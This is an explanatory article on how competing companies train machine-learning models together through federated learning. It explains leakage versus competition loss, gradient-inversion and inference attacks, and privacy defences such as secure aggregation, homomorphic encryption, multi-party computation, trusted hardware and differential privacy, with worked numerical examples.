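# Privacy techniques in federated learning and the willingness of competing companies to train models together

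## What does a company share when it trains a model with its rivals?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They intended it for mobile phones, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to upload.

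Organisations have since adopted the method, including some direct competitors. *Know Your Data to Harness Federated Machine Learning*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that pathology departments in competing private hospitals train a shared diagnostic algorithm this way. It also explains that the best partner may be a rival, because a company that knows a lot about each customer but has too few of them needs data on more customers of the same kind, which other firms in its industry have. In cross-silo federated learning, a few organisations train one model together while each keeps its data on its own systems.

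### One round of training

A coordinator, which may be a member of the group or a neutral operator, holds the current version of the shared model. For present purposes a model is a long list of numbers called weights, which set how strongly one part of a neural network acts on another. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends the current weights to every company.
2. Each company trains the model on its own data, which shifts the weights so that the model makes fewer errors on that data.
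3. Each company returns its new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the old. That difference is the company's update.
4. The coordinator averages what it receives, counting each company in proportion to its data, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

The rounds continue for a fixed number of times or until the model performs well enough, and the companies then keep the final version. McMahan and colleagues call the procedure federated averaging and write the fourth step as

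$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here *K* is the number of companies, *n_k* is the number of records company *k* holds, *n* is the total number of records across all the companies, and *w* with superscript *k* stands for the weights company *k* returns in the round.

Take three companies and a single weight that stands at 0.50 when the round begins.

| Company | Records | Share of all records | Weight returned | Update | Share × update |
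|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| B | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

The last column adds up to +0.07, so the new shared weight is 0.57. Averaging the returned weights directly gives the same answer: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. The coordinator does this for every weight in the model. One fairly small network for reading handwritten digits in the 2016 experiments had 1,663,370 weights.

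Companies can do more or less work in the second step. At minimum, a company computes and sends one gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error on its data would change with each weight. In full federated averaging, it takes many small training steps before it sends anything. With *E* passes through its data in batches of size *B*, company *k* takes *E* × *n_k* / *B* steps, so two passes in batches of 1,000 would mean 1,200 steps for company A and 200 for company C. The extra local work reduces communication: McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with single gradients. The method also relies on every company starting the round from the same weights. In their experiments, averaging two digit-reading models gave a poor result when the models had started from different random weights, but produced a model better than either when they had started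 from the same weights.

Companies use both designs. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies combined gradients after every training step.

### What leaves the building

A company that trains a model with its rivals shares training signals, which let the shared model learn from the company's data. These signals can be gradients, updated weights or, in some variants of the method, predictions. Companies that hold different facts about the same customers, such as a bank and a shop in one town, exchange intermediate results of the calculation, which are also training signals.

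A training signal cannot contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, though how much less depends on the model. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a text only by the words that occur in it. If a phone sends the gradient computed on everything its owner typed, the weights for absent words have a gradient of zero, so the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the owner used. A drug company that describes each molecule by its chemical fragments would, in principle, reveal a list of fragments in the same way. The sum of many gradients from a denser model, such as one for images, is harder to attack, though McMahan and colleagues add that attacks are still possible.

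So it is true that "the data never leaves the company", but this does not establish that the data stays private. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by several dozen researchers, observe that the basic method offers no formal guarantee of privacy. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a European Union (2025) briefing for data-protection officials, says that reconstructing training data from gradients and weights is difficult, and in most cases perhaps impossible. But it tells organisations to examine each system and not to assume that what they exchange is anonymous.

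### Companies and phones

Much of the technology was developed for phones, a setting researchers call cross-device federated learning, and companies differ from phones in ways that matter for secrecy. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of participants at 2 to 100 for organisations and up to ten billion for devices. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) likewise describes groups of fewer than a hundred organisations. A phone probably takes part in a given training task once, without an identifier the coordinator can use to contact it, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out because a battery runs low or a connection fails. A company is identifiable, is almost always online and can take part in every round.

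Averaging hides a company's update less well when few companies take part. A round of training on phones typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and one phone's contribution almost disappears in the average. Company B in the example above supplies 30% of the average round after round, which gives an observer a long series of updates from one known source.

Companies can also protect themselves with contracts. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, mostly in healthcare and finance. Every project ran under legal agreements, which covered terms such as who may use the model and what a member pays for a breach. Every working deployment relied on a single trusted coordinator. Some interviewees said their projects used no special privacy techniques because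 the collaboration did not require them. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that contracts provide some of the protection that technical researchers tend to seek from cryptography.

Companies also differ from phone users in that they compete with each other. Even if its data stays secret, a bank may well lose business because another bank has become better at spotting fraud, whereas nobody loses business when a stranger's phone keyboard gets better at guessing the next word.

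### Leakage and competition loss

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) distinguishes two obstacles to joint training. One is privacy, which federated learning partly addresses. The other is incentives, because a company that helps train a shared model also improves its competitors' models and may earn less as a result.

Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *Technical Report*, use the example of a city where a few taxi firms dominate the market, each using its own records of trips and traffic to train a model that schedules drivers. Suppose two of them train the model together. The second firm might study the first firm's updates, work out which districts bring it the most early-morning passengers, and send its own cars there. This is leakage, which happens when others infer something about a company's data from its updates or from the finished model. The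 first firm could also lose customers without any leakage, because better scheduling shortens waits for the second firm's passengers and some of the first firm's customers switch. The researchers call this competition loss, and in their model two companies collaborate only when the gain from a better model outweighs it.

Training a model with rivals can harm a company by leaking its secrets or by improving its rivals' predictions. Both harms reduce its profit, so the way to distinguish them is by whether perfect secrecy would prevent them, rather than by the size or type of damage. If a rival infers which disease a drug company is working on and develops a drug for it first, better secrecy would have prevented the harm. If the rival's predictions improve because the shared model is good, the harm would have occurred even with perfect secrecy.

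The main privacy techniques limit what others can infer about a company's data. Secure aggregation lets the coordinator see the sum of all updates but not any single one. Differential privacy adds noise so that adding or removing one protected unit of data, such as a customer, changes the output little. Companies train together to get a model that works well, and neither technique stops that model from working well for a rival too. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a paper on collaboration among competitors, stresses that all organisations usually receive the same final model while competing in the markets where they use it.

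The economic literature supports this separation because its arguments do not depend on federated learning. Tsoy and Konstantinov note that their framework applies whatever procedure the companies use to learn from the combined data. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that give each other raw records with no privacy protection. In its model, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by the probability that a visiting customer buys. Receiving data always raises that probability, but the firm's market share can fall if its competitors improve too much. The taxi firms face the same conflict when their data stays in-house.

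Privacy techniques can still affect competition loss indirectly. Noise makes the shared model worse, which reduces both a company's own gain and its rival's. Hiding individual updates also makes it harder to see who contributed little, and Avent and colleagues describe the fear of free-riding, in which a competitor contributes less but receives the same final model. Not all of these side effects make joining more attractive.

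### Whom a company may distrust, and what it wants to hide

In plain federated averaging, companies' information is most exposed at the coordinator, which receives each company's update separately. McMahan and colleagues concede that the method still requires some trust in the coordinator. The coordinator could be what security researchers call honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or malicious, meaning that it also tampers with the procedure.

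The other members see less in each round, but they have stronger motives. Avent and colleagues point out that companies often release the finished model only to those who trained it, which makes outsiders less of a concern and fellow members more of one. A member sees each new version of the shared model and knows its own contribution. Company A in the example contributed 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the new value of 0.57. If it knows how much data each company holds, it can work out that B and C together contributed 0.21, but not what either of them sent.

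Members that collude can learn more by subtraction. If C tells A that it supplied 0.09, A knows that the remaining 0.12 came from B. Dividing that by B's share of the data, 0.3, gives 0.40, the exact weight B returned. In a group of two, a company can do this calculation without an accomplice.

Finally, someone may attack the finished model, perhaps a customer who can only send it questions or a business partner who has a full copy. The attacker can try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or to extract parts of the data. Contracts among the members do not bind an outsider who gets hold of the model.

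Members might also sabotage the training. Oldenhof and colleagues set this possibility aside for the drug companies, arguing that a saboteur would damage its own model too and that the partners audit the code. The first reason applies only to a member that needs the model, not to one that joined mainly to watch or hinder its rivals.

The information a company wants to keep from these parties depends on its industry. Banks and hospitals, which have legal duties to the people in their records, put protecting those records first. Drug companies worry more about trade secrets. Most of the data in MELLODDY was not yet patented. Oldenhof and colleagues gave the highest severity rating to the risk that one participant learns another is using a particular compound, since this could reveal the second company's business strategy.

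A company's research direction can be secret even when no individual record is. Simm, Humbeck and colleagues (2021) report in *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* that drug companies keep confidential which biological targets they pursue and which laboratory tests they run. Even the fact that one company's molecules resemble another's is sensitive. A technique that conceals any single customer or compound may therefore still expose the pattern that a competitor would most like to see.

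In federated averaging, the coordinator needs the size of each company's dataset, *n_k*, to compute the average. A company that would rather not reveal this number must find a way to hide it, persuade the others to do without it, or misstate it. Colin-Mourre and colleagues address the last possibility by designing their data-sharing contract so that firms gain nothing by under-declaring.

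## How can a company's updates be hidden from its rivals?

In plain federated averaging, the coordinator receives each company's update separately, and an update can reveal the data behind it. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed how to rebuild training images pixel by pixel, and texts word by word, from gradients alone. Engineers had long assumed that sharing gradients was harmless, because a gradient looks nothing like the records used to compute it.

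### Rebuilding data from an update

The attack works because the coordinator has its own copy of the model. It can calculate the gradient that any record would produce, so it can test guesses. It starts with random noise, computes the gradient that the noise would give, compares this with the gradient the company sent, and adjusts the guess to shrink the difference. After thousands of adjustments the guess may resemble the real record. In symbols, the attacker looks for

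$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\ \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

Here *x\** is the company's record, *y\** is its label (the answer the model should give), *x* and *y* are the attacker's guesses, ∇*L* is the gradient of the model's error, and *d* measures the distance between two gradients.

With some networks the attacker can calculate a record directly instead of guessing it. Suppose the first layer connects every neuron to every entry of the record, and a neuron passes on its result only when the result is positive. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for each of the neuron's weights equals the matching entry of the record times some number *c*, and the gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant it adds) equals *c*. For example, if a bank customer is aged 40 with 3 loans and *c* is 0.2, the weight gradients are 8 and 0.6, and dividing them by the bias gradient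 of 0.2 gives back 40 and 3. When two records activate the same neuron, the division gives a useless blend of the two.

Large batches used to offer some protection for this reason. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got around this by subtracting each recovered record's contribution from the gradient. If a neuron had been shared by that record and only one other, they could then recover the other record and repeat the process. Without tampering with the model, they recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, and every record in a batch of 64 from a table of data. When they altered the model's biases before sending it out, they recovered more than 90% of the records in batches of several hundred on many datasets.

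These results apply to networks with the right kind of first layer, and to companies that send one gradient from one batch. The tested network had only two layers, and the attacks without tampering used its random starting weights. But simple networks like this are common for tables of customer data, so a bank has more reason to worry than a hospital that trains a large model on scans.

Large image models, however, seem harder to attack. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the guess-and-adjust attack on modern networks. They gave the attacker several advantages, including one image at a time and the correct labels. The attack recovered only noise or a faint overall colour from three normally trained object detectors. From five modern image classifiers, it recovered coarse shapes in one case, traces of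 colour in two and almost nothing in the other two. The researchers conclude that reconstruction "appears improbable" in such systems. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, but their tests are detailed and they state the limits clearly. They studied only images, and they excluded attackers who tamper with the model or know what the data typically looks like.

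The two studies are compatible. Valadi and colleagues left out attacks by division because these usually require tampering, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi later made one work without tampering on a simpler network. Small design choices can also matter a great deal. When Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of one network with the same size and depth, the order of the steps inside each block decided whether the attack succeeded. A company therefore has to test its own model, because general findings about how easy attacks are may not apply to it.

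Companies can also make their updates harder to attack by taking many training steps before sending each one. The update then combines gradients computed at a series of intermediate weights that the attacker never sees. An attacker can simulate the local training, but *NL-SME* (2025) notes that the computation required grows with the number of simulated steps, and proposes a method that avoids the simulation. Its tests used small images. *CENSOR* (2025) evaluated five attacks and concluded that the threat lies mostly in the first few passes through the data.

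According to *ARES* (2026), attacks that match gradients without tampering are usually limited to batches of fewer than 64 records. *TIGER* (2026), which concerns language models, warns against relying on such limits, since existing attacks may fail on larger batches or noisy gradients because the attacks are weak. *SOMP* (2026) supports this warning, describing early attacks on text that worked only on short texts or small batches, and a later one that reconstructed whole batches exactly.

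*MineGrad* (2026) tested an attack on LoRA, a method that reduces the computation needed to adapt a language model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The attack recovered texts almost perfectly from the gradients of these matrices. The four models tested have at most a few hundred million weights, far fewer than today's leading models, but the result shows that a company can expose its text even when it shares gradients for only a small part of a model.

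The risk of an attack can affect a project even if no attack occurs. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that each provider might be able to reconstruct sensitive information from the other's weights, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risks.

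### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the total of the updates, which is all it needs, while hiding the individual ones. The best-known version, which Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed at Google for phones, appears in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One company adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the mask cancels out when the coordinator sums the masked updates.

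Suppose companies A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and −2 for one weight. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 12. The companies calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so −12 becomes 88.

| Company | Update | Masks | Update plus masks | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31 +58 | 93 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31 +12 | −12 | 88 |
| C | −2 | −58 −12 | −72 | 28 |
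| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 | 209, which becomes 9 |

The coordinator receives 93, 88 and 28 and obtains 9, the true total. It learns nothing more about B's update from the 88, because it does not know B's masks. The update could be 7, with masks that add up to 81, or 20, with masks that add up to 68. Since the masks are random, both are equally likely. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that, in general, the masked messages look like random numbers with the right sum.

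This argument depends on working modulo 100. With ordinary addition, an unusually large message would suggest a large update. The companies first round their updates to whole numbers. They must also choose a modulus big enough for any total they might reach and treat the upper half of the range as negative, so that a total of 97 means −3.

Secure aggregation can also hide how much data each company has. In federated averaging, the coordinator weights each update by the company's number of records, but the companies can do the weighting themselves. Each company multiplies its update by its number of records, then sends the product and the number of records under separate masks. In the earlier example of three companies with a million records between them, the coordinator would see two totals, 70,000 and 1,000,000. Dividing the first by the second gives the correct change of 0.07.

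### Keys and missing members

Each pair of companies needs a million masks for a model with a million weights, and new masks in every round. If a company used the same masks in two rounds, the coordinator could subtract the company's first message from its second and see exactly how the company's update had changed.

The companies avoid sending long lists of masks by agreeing on one short secret and expanding it. They use a method called Diffie–Hellman key agreement. A picks a private number *a* and publishes *g^a*, where *g* is a number everyone knows and the calculation uses a very large modulus. B picks *b* and publishes *g^b*. A then raises B's public number to the power *a*, B raises A's to the power *b*, and both arrive at the same secret:

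$$(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^{ab}$$

The coordinator can pass the public numbers along but cannot work out the secret from them. Each company feeds the secret into a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers, and uses the list as its masks.

If a company drops out partway through, its masks no longer cancel. Suppose C loses its connection before sending its message. The coordinator adds 93 and 88, keeps the last two digits, and gets 81, although A and B's true total is 11. The extra 70 is the sum of the masks that A and B shared with C, 58 and 12.

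To prepare for this, every company splits its private key into pieces at the start and gives one to each member. With this technique, called Shamir's secret sharing, a chosen number of pieces is enough to rebuild the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. If the chosen number is two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives one point on the line. Any two members can work out the line from their points, but a member with only one point can't, because infinitely many lines pass through it. When C drops out, the others hand over their pieces of C's key, and the coordinator uses them to rebuild the key, recalculate the two masks and remove them.

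This repair can expose C's update if C's message was only late. If 28 arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt the masks, the coordinator can calculate 28 + 58 + 12 = 98, which stands for −2, C's update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each company add a second mask of its own and distribute pieces of that mask too. If C's own mask is 40, it sends 68, and a coordinator that knows only the shared masks gets 38 instead of −2. The coordinator may ask for pieces of a company's key if that company dropped out, or pieces of its own mask if it stayed. An honest member never hands over both for the same company.

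A malicious coordinator could still tell some members that C had dropped out and others that it had stayed, and collect both sets of pieces. To prevent this, members in the stronger version of the protocol first sign the list of companies that remain and check each other's signatures. They also need a reliable record of who owns which public key, because a coordinator could otherwise invent members and put a real company in a group of impostors. This is easier for companies than for phones, because a few companies that know each other can check keys directly.

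Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a coordinator colluding with fewer members than the threshold learns nothing about the other members' updates except their sum. A higher threshold protects against more colluding members but allows fewer dropouts. Companies are almost always online, so they can set it high.

The protocol adds fairly little traffic. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, it required 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates openly. Much of the increase comes from leaving room for the total, since the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take up 26 bits. Ten companies would need only 20 bits per number, or 1.25 times the original size, plus a small amount for keys.

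### What a small group still reveals

Secure aggregation was designed for large numbers of participants, but a group of rival companies is small. Masks can't stop a member from subtracting its own update from the total. If only companies A and B take part, A's update is 4 and the total is 11, then A can work out that B's update is 7.

In a larger group, all the members but one can collude to isolate the last one's update in the same way. *DHSA* (2022), which designs secure aggregation for small groups of organisations, therefore aims to withstand a coordinator that colludes with all but two members. The colluding parties still learn the sum of the two remaining updates.

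*Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) proves that colluding parties learn only the sum of the honest members' updates. However, the theorem includes the case where dropouts leave a single honest member. The sum is then that member's update, so the guarantee holds but doesn't hide the update. To protect its members, a consortium has to set a minimum number of participants and cancel the round when fewer turn up.

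Changes in membership can also expose a company's update. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) describes a group in which members 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only 1 and 2 in the next. In the example above, the first total is 9. If C then stays away and the other updates barely change, the second total is about 11, and subtracting it from the first gives roughly C's update of −2.

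The coordinator can work out individual updates even if no company leaves for good. Suppose A and B train in one round, B and C in the next, and A and C in the one after, with totals of 11, 5 and 2, and each company's update stays the same. The totals sum to 18 and count each company twice, so the three updates add up to 9. Subtracting each total from 9 gives −2 for C, 4 for A and 7 for B. A coordinator that picks participants at random can recover every individual update within a number of rounds proportional to the number of participants, as So and colleagues show.

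This calculation depends on updates staying nearly the same from round to round, which happens mainly towards the end of training. Reconstructing records works best at the beginning, according to *CENSOR*, so an honest-but-curious coordinator may rarely get good conditions for both. A malicious coordinator can create those conditions by sending out the same weights twice, since companies that start from the same weights and use the same data will return much the same update. To prevent this calculation, So and colleagues propose dividing participants into fixed batches that always train together. Fewer participants can then join each round, which slows training. A small consortium can more simply require everyone to take part in every round, and skip a round when somebody is missing.

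Even when no participant drops out, everyone still sees the total of the updates. An attacker can treat it as a gradient from one very large batch and try to reconstruct records from it. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that secure aggregation still prevents anyone from tracing leaked information to a particular participant. This helps when the participants' records look alike, but less when a record's content identifies its owner, for example when a reconstructed payment comes from a region where only one of the banks has branches. A member can also rule out records from its own data, which in a group of three leaves only two possible owners.

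Rivals can also see the finished model. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) proposes a protocol for medical institutions but does not claim to prevent inferences from the final model, which differential privacy addresses. It also does not claim to stop members from sending harmful updates, which are harder to detect once individual contributions are hidden.

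### Adding encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The companies encrypt their updates, the coordinator adds them in encrypted form, and whoever has the key decrypts the total.

One scheme, which Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, in *SoK*, include in their survey of secure aggregation, turns addition into multiplication. A company with update *x* encodes it as 1 + *xN*, where *N* is a large public number, and everyone calculates modulo *N*². Multiplying two encodings gives

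$$(1+aN)(1+bN) = 1+(a+b)N+abN^2$$

The last term is a multiple of *N*², so it disappears modulo *N*². With *N* = 100, A encodes 4 as 401 and B encodes 7 as 701. Their product is 281,101, which leaves 1,101 modulo 10,000, the encoding of 11. These encodings hide nothing by themselves, so each company also multiplies its encoding by a secret factor that depends on its key. A trusted party chooses the keys in advance so that the factors cancel when the coordinator multiplies the results together and applies its own key.

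Other schemes give the decryption key to the companies, so the coordinator can add up the encrypted updates without seeing even the total. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) presents a scheme for groups of organisations that do not want the coordinator to learn the model at all. This suits rivals that hire a coordinator they do not fully trust, such as a cloud company.

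If all the companies share one decryption key, any one of them can expose everybody's updates by passing it to the coordinator. Giving each company its own key and requiring all of them to cooperate in decryption prevents this, but the companies must check what they decrypt, because a malicious coordinator could present one company's encrypted update as the total.

Estimates of encryption's overhead vary widely. At the low end, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) trained a small neural network to predict heart disease. Encrypted updates took up 5.4 MB, encryption took 0.013 seconds and decryption 0.007, and accuracy hardly changed. *FedHENet* (2026), which needs only one round of training, reports 2.25 times the traffic and less than 5% more computing time.

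At the high end of reported traffic, *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026) found that the coordinator received more than 13 GiB per round for models of about 2,000 weights that took up at most 0.02 MiB unencrypted. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) calculated that a scheme that encrypts every bit separately would need 381 GB of traffic per step for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Other schemes in the same comparison needed far less. The figures come from different models and set-ups, but they suggest that the choice of scheme, and how many numbers it packs into one encrypted message, affects traffic more than the decision to encrypt.

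Updates to large models remain difficult to hide. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes a system in which fifty participants adapted language models, including one with three billion weights, over 200 rounds. The system limits overhead by encrypting only part of each update and sending the rest unencrypted. How safe this is depends on what the unencrypted part contains, and *MineGrad*'s reconstructions from small added matrices are a reason for caution.

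### Splitting updates between servers

In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. In federated learning, each company can split its update into random pieces and send one piece to each of several servers. For example, if company A's update is 4, it can split it into 35, 90 and 79, which add up to 204, or 4 modulo 100.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
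|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's update | 35 | 90 | 79 | 4 |
| B's update | 60 | 22 | 25 | 7 |
| C's update | 11 | 48 | 39 | −2 |
| Total at each server | 6 | 60 | 43 | 9 |

Each server adds the pieces it received and publishes the total, and the three totals add up to 9. Neither one server nor two together can work out any company's update. All three together can work out every update, so the companies have to trust that at least one server will refuse to collude.

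*MPCFL* (Kaminaga, Awaysheh and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype with three companies and three servers. For small models, combining the updates took 7 to 16 seconds per round, and uploading them took another 3 to 10. This is slow for such models but tolerable when each round includes hours of local training. Each company must send every server a piece at least as large as its full update, so using three servers at least triples the traffic.

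The researchers suggest that members could run the servers themselves or pay outsiders to do so. Finding operators that everyone believes are independent may be harder in an industry where companies share a cloud provider, owners or consultants. But rivals that distrust each other may be well suited to running one server each, since none wants the others to see its update.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor. The machine's owner cannot read its contents, but outsiders can check which code it runs. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. A company compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of a program it has inspected, and sends its data only if they match. Inside the sealed part, the program works on unencrypted numbers, so it avoids the heavy computation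 that homomorphic encryption requires.

Google has moved the training of models for its phone keyboard to such hardware. Its earlier system combined secure aggregation with added noise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it with a list of the programs that may use it. A separate service, also in sealed hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the list and the programs in a public log, where anyone can inspect them.

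Google trained an English keyboard model this way in three weeks, while its predecessor took two months, and people typed equally well with both. The work ran on as few as 14 machines. The largest models trained this way so far have 10 million weights, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors inside the sealed environment.

In this design the data leaves the phone, though in encrypted form, whereas federated learning usually promises to keep it there. A bank or drug company whose lawyers approved a project on the condition that records stay in-house could not copy the design unchanged. It could use the sealed hardware only to combine updates, as Meta did in an earlier system where the phones computed the gradients. Intel's OpenFL software also puts sealed hardware at the participants' end, so that the coordinator can check which code produced an update before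 accepting it.

In return, the companies have to trust the chip maker and, to some extent, whoever has access to the machine. An outsider may learn something from how long a program runs or how it uses memory, known as side channels. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), all Google employees, identified side channels in Google's own platform that an insider could use to get around its privacy guarantees. A consortium of rivals therefore has good reason not to let one member host the machine.

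Most published deployments of these techniques come from companies that serve millions of phones. Apple, Google and Meta also use sealed hardware to run language models for phone users, but this involves no joint training. Interviews by Kuo and colleagues suggest that organisations that train together have tended to rely on a trusted coordinator instead. The prototypes show that rivals could train together with less trust, and the overhead is often modest for small models.

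### Which technique stops whom

None of these techniques prevents a member from studying the finished model, unless the companies also add noise to it. The techniques differ mainly in how they deal with the coordinator. In the table, groups have at least three members, and everyone sees the new shared model after each round.

| Technique | Coordinator that follows the procedure | Coordinator that cheats | One curious member | All members but one, colluding |
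|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | Sees every update | Sees every update and can alter the model to extract more | Can work out the sum of the others' updates | Can work out the last member's update |
| Secure aggregation | Sees only the sum | Sees only the sum if members sign and check the lists, but can still alter the model | Same as above | Same as above |
| Homomorphic encryption, one shared key | Sees only encrypted updates | Can read every update with one member's help | Same as above, and can read any encrypted update it intercepts | Same as above |
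| Homomorphic encryption, separate keys | Sees encrypted updates and, in some schemes, the sum | Can read one update if members decrypt it by mistake | Same as plain averaging | Same as above |
| Multi-party computation | Each server sees random pieces | Can read every update if all the servers collude | Same as plain averaging | Same as above |
| Trusted execution environment | Sees only what the program releases | Can learn more through side channels or flaws in the hardware | Same as plain averaging | Same as above |

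## What does differential privacy add, and what does it cost?

A member of a consortium can try two kinds of attack on the finished model. Membership inference aims to reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference aims to reveal something about a whole dataset, such as the share of a bank's customers who earn more than a certain amount. Secure aggregation does not prevent either attack. Differential privacy adds noise during training, which limits what anyone can infer from the model but also makes the model less accurate.

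### What the finished model reveals

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones. To exploit this, an attacker trains its own models on similar data, so that it knows which records went into them. It compares these models' confidence and the size of their errors on records inside and outside the training data, then looks for the same differences in the shared model.

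The attacker in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) can only query the model and does not know which member held the record. A successful attack shows that some member had the record, which in a group of two is enough for each company to learn about the other. *Res-MIA* (2026) presents an attack that needs only the final model and no extra training.

Which records a company trained on can be a trade secret, as with the compounds that the drug companies in MELLODDY used. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes an attacker in chip making who tests a model on microscope images from a proprietary design kit to learn whether the kit was in the training data. *FPLIER* (2026), a system for joint analysis of biological data, lets each consortium member attack the finished model with its own records.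 A member that finds the model too revealing can block its release and leave the consortium.

Property inference uses similar methods on a whole dataset. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) studies two organisations that train a model on their combined data with perfect secure computation, so that each sees only the model's outputs. One of them wants to know whether some group, such as people with high incomes, makes up a third or two-thirds of its partner's data. It trains 100 practice models on its own data plus invented partner data, 50 for each proportion. It sends every practice model the same queries, at most 1,000, and trains a simple classifier to recognise the proportion from the outputs. It then sends those queries to the shared model and applies the classifier to the outputs.

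The attack was right 61% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best on income in US census records. Removing the sensitive column from the data often helped little, because other columns, such as occupation, correlate with it. Accuracy still ranged from 59% to 96%. The test was easier than a real attack, since the attacker only had to choose between two very different mixes. The attacker also needed extra data resembling its partner's, but a competitor in the same industry probably has some. In return for this exposure, the honest organisation improved its model by 0.58% to 5.9%.

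A member can also learn from how the shared model changes over time. Brunner and Montuoro (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, consider competing manufacturers that train a model to predict defective parts. When one of them introduces a new product, its defect rate changes, and so do its updates. They simulated this with images and census records, dividing the data among 2 to 10 members. Partway through training, they changed the mix of labels at one member, or at three members in the group of ten. A curious member that compared successive versions of the shared model saw a clear jump, even where the model's measured error looked normal. It could not always tell which rival had changed its production, but Brunner and Montuoro point out that knowing that one of them had may be enough.

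### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy is a requirement that a procedure can meet, and many procedures meet it, as *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) stresses. A training procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one protected unit, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

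The outputs are the models that training might produce, which vary because training adds random noise. *S* could be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain record was in the data. Under the inequality, the record's presence makes training at most *e^ε* times as likely to produce such a model, plus a small allowance δ (delta), often 1 in 100,000.

The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. The table shows how sure the attacker can become that it was, ignoring δ.

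| ε | Largest ratio, *e^ε* | Attacker's certainty, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

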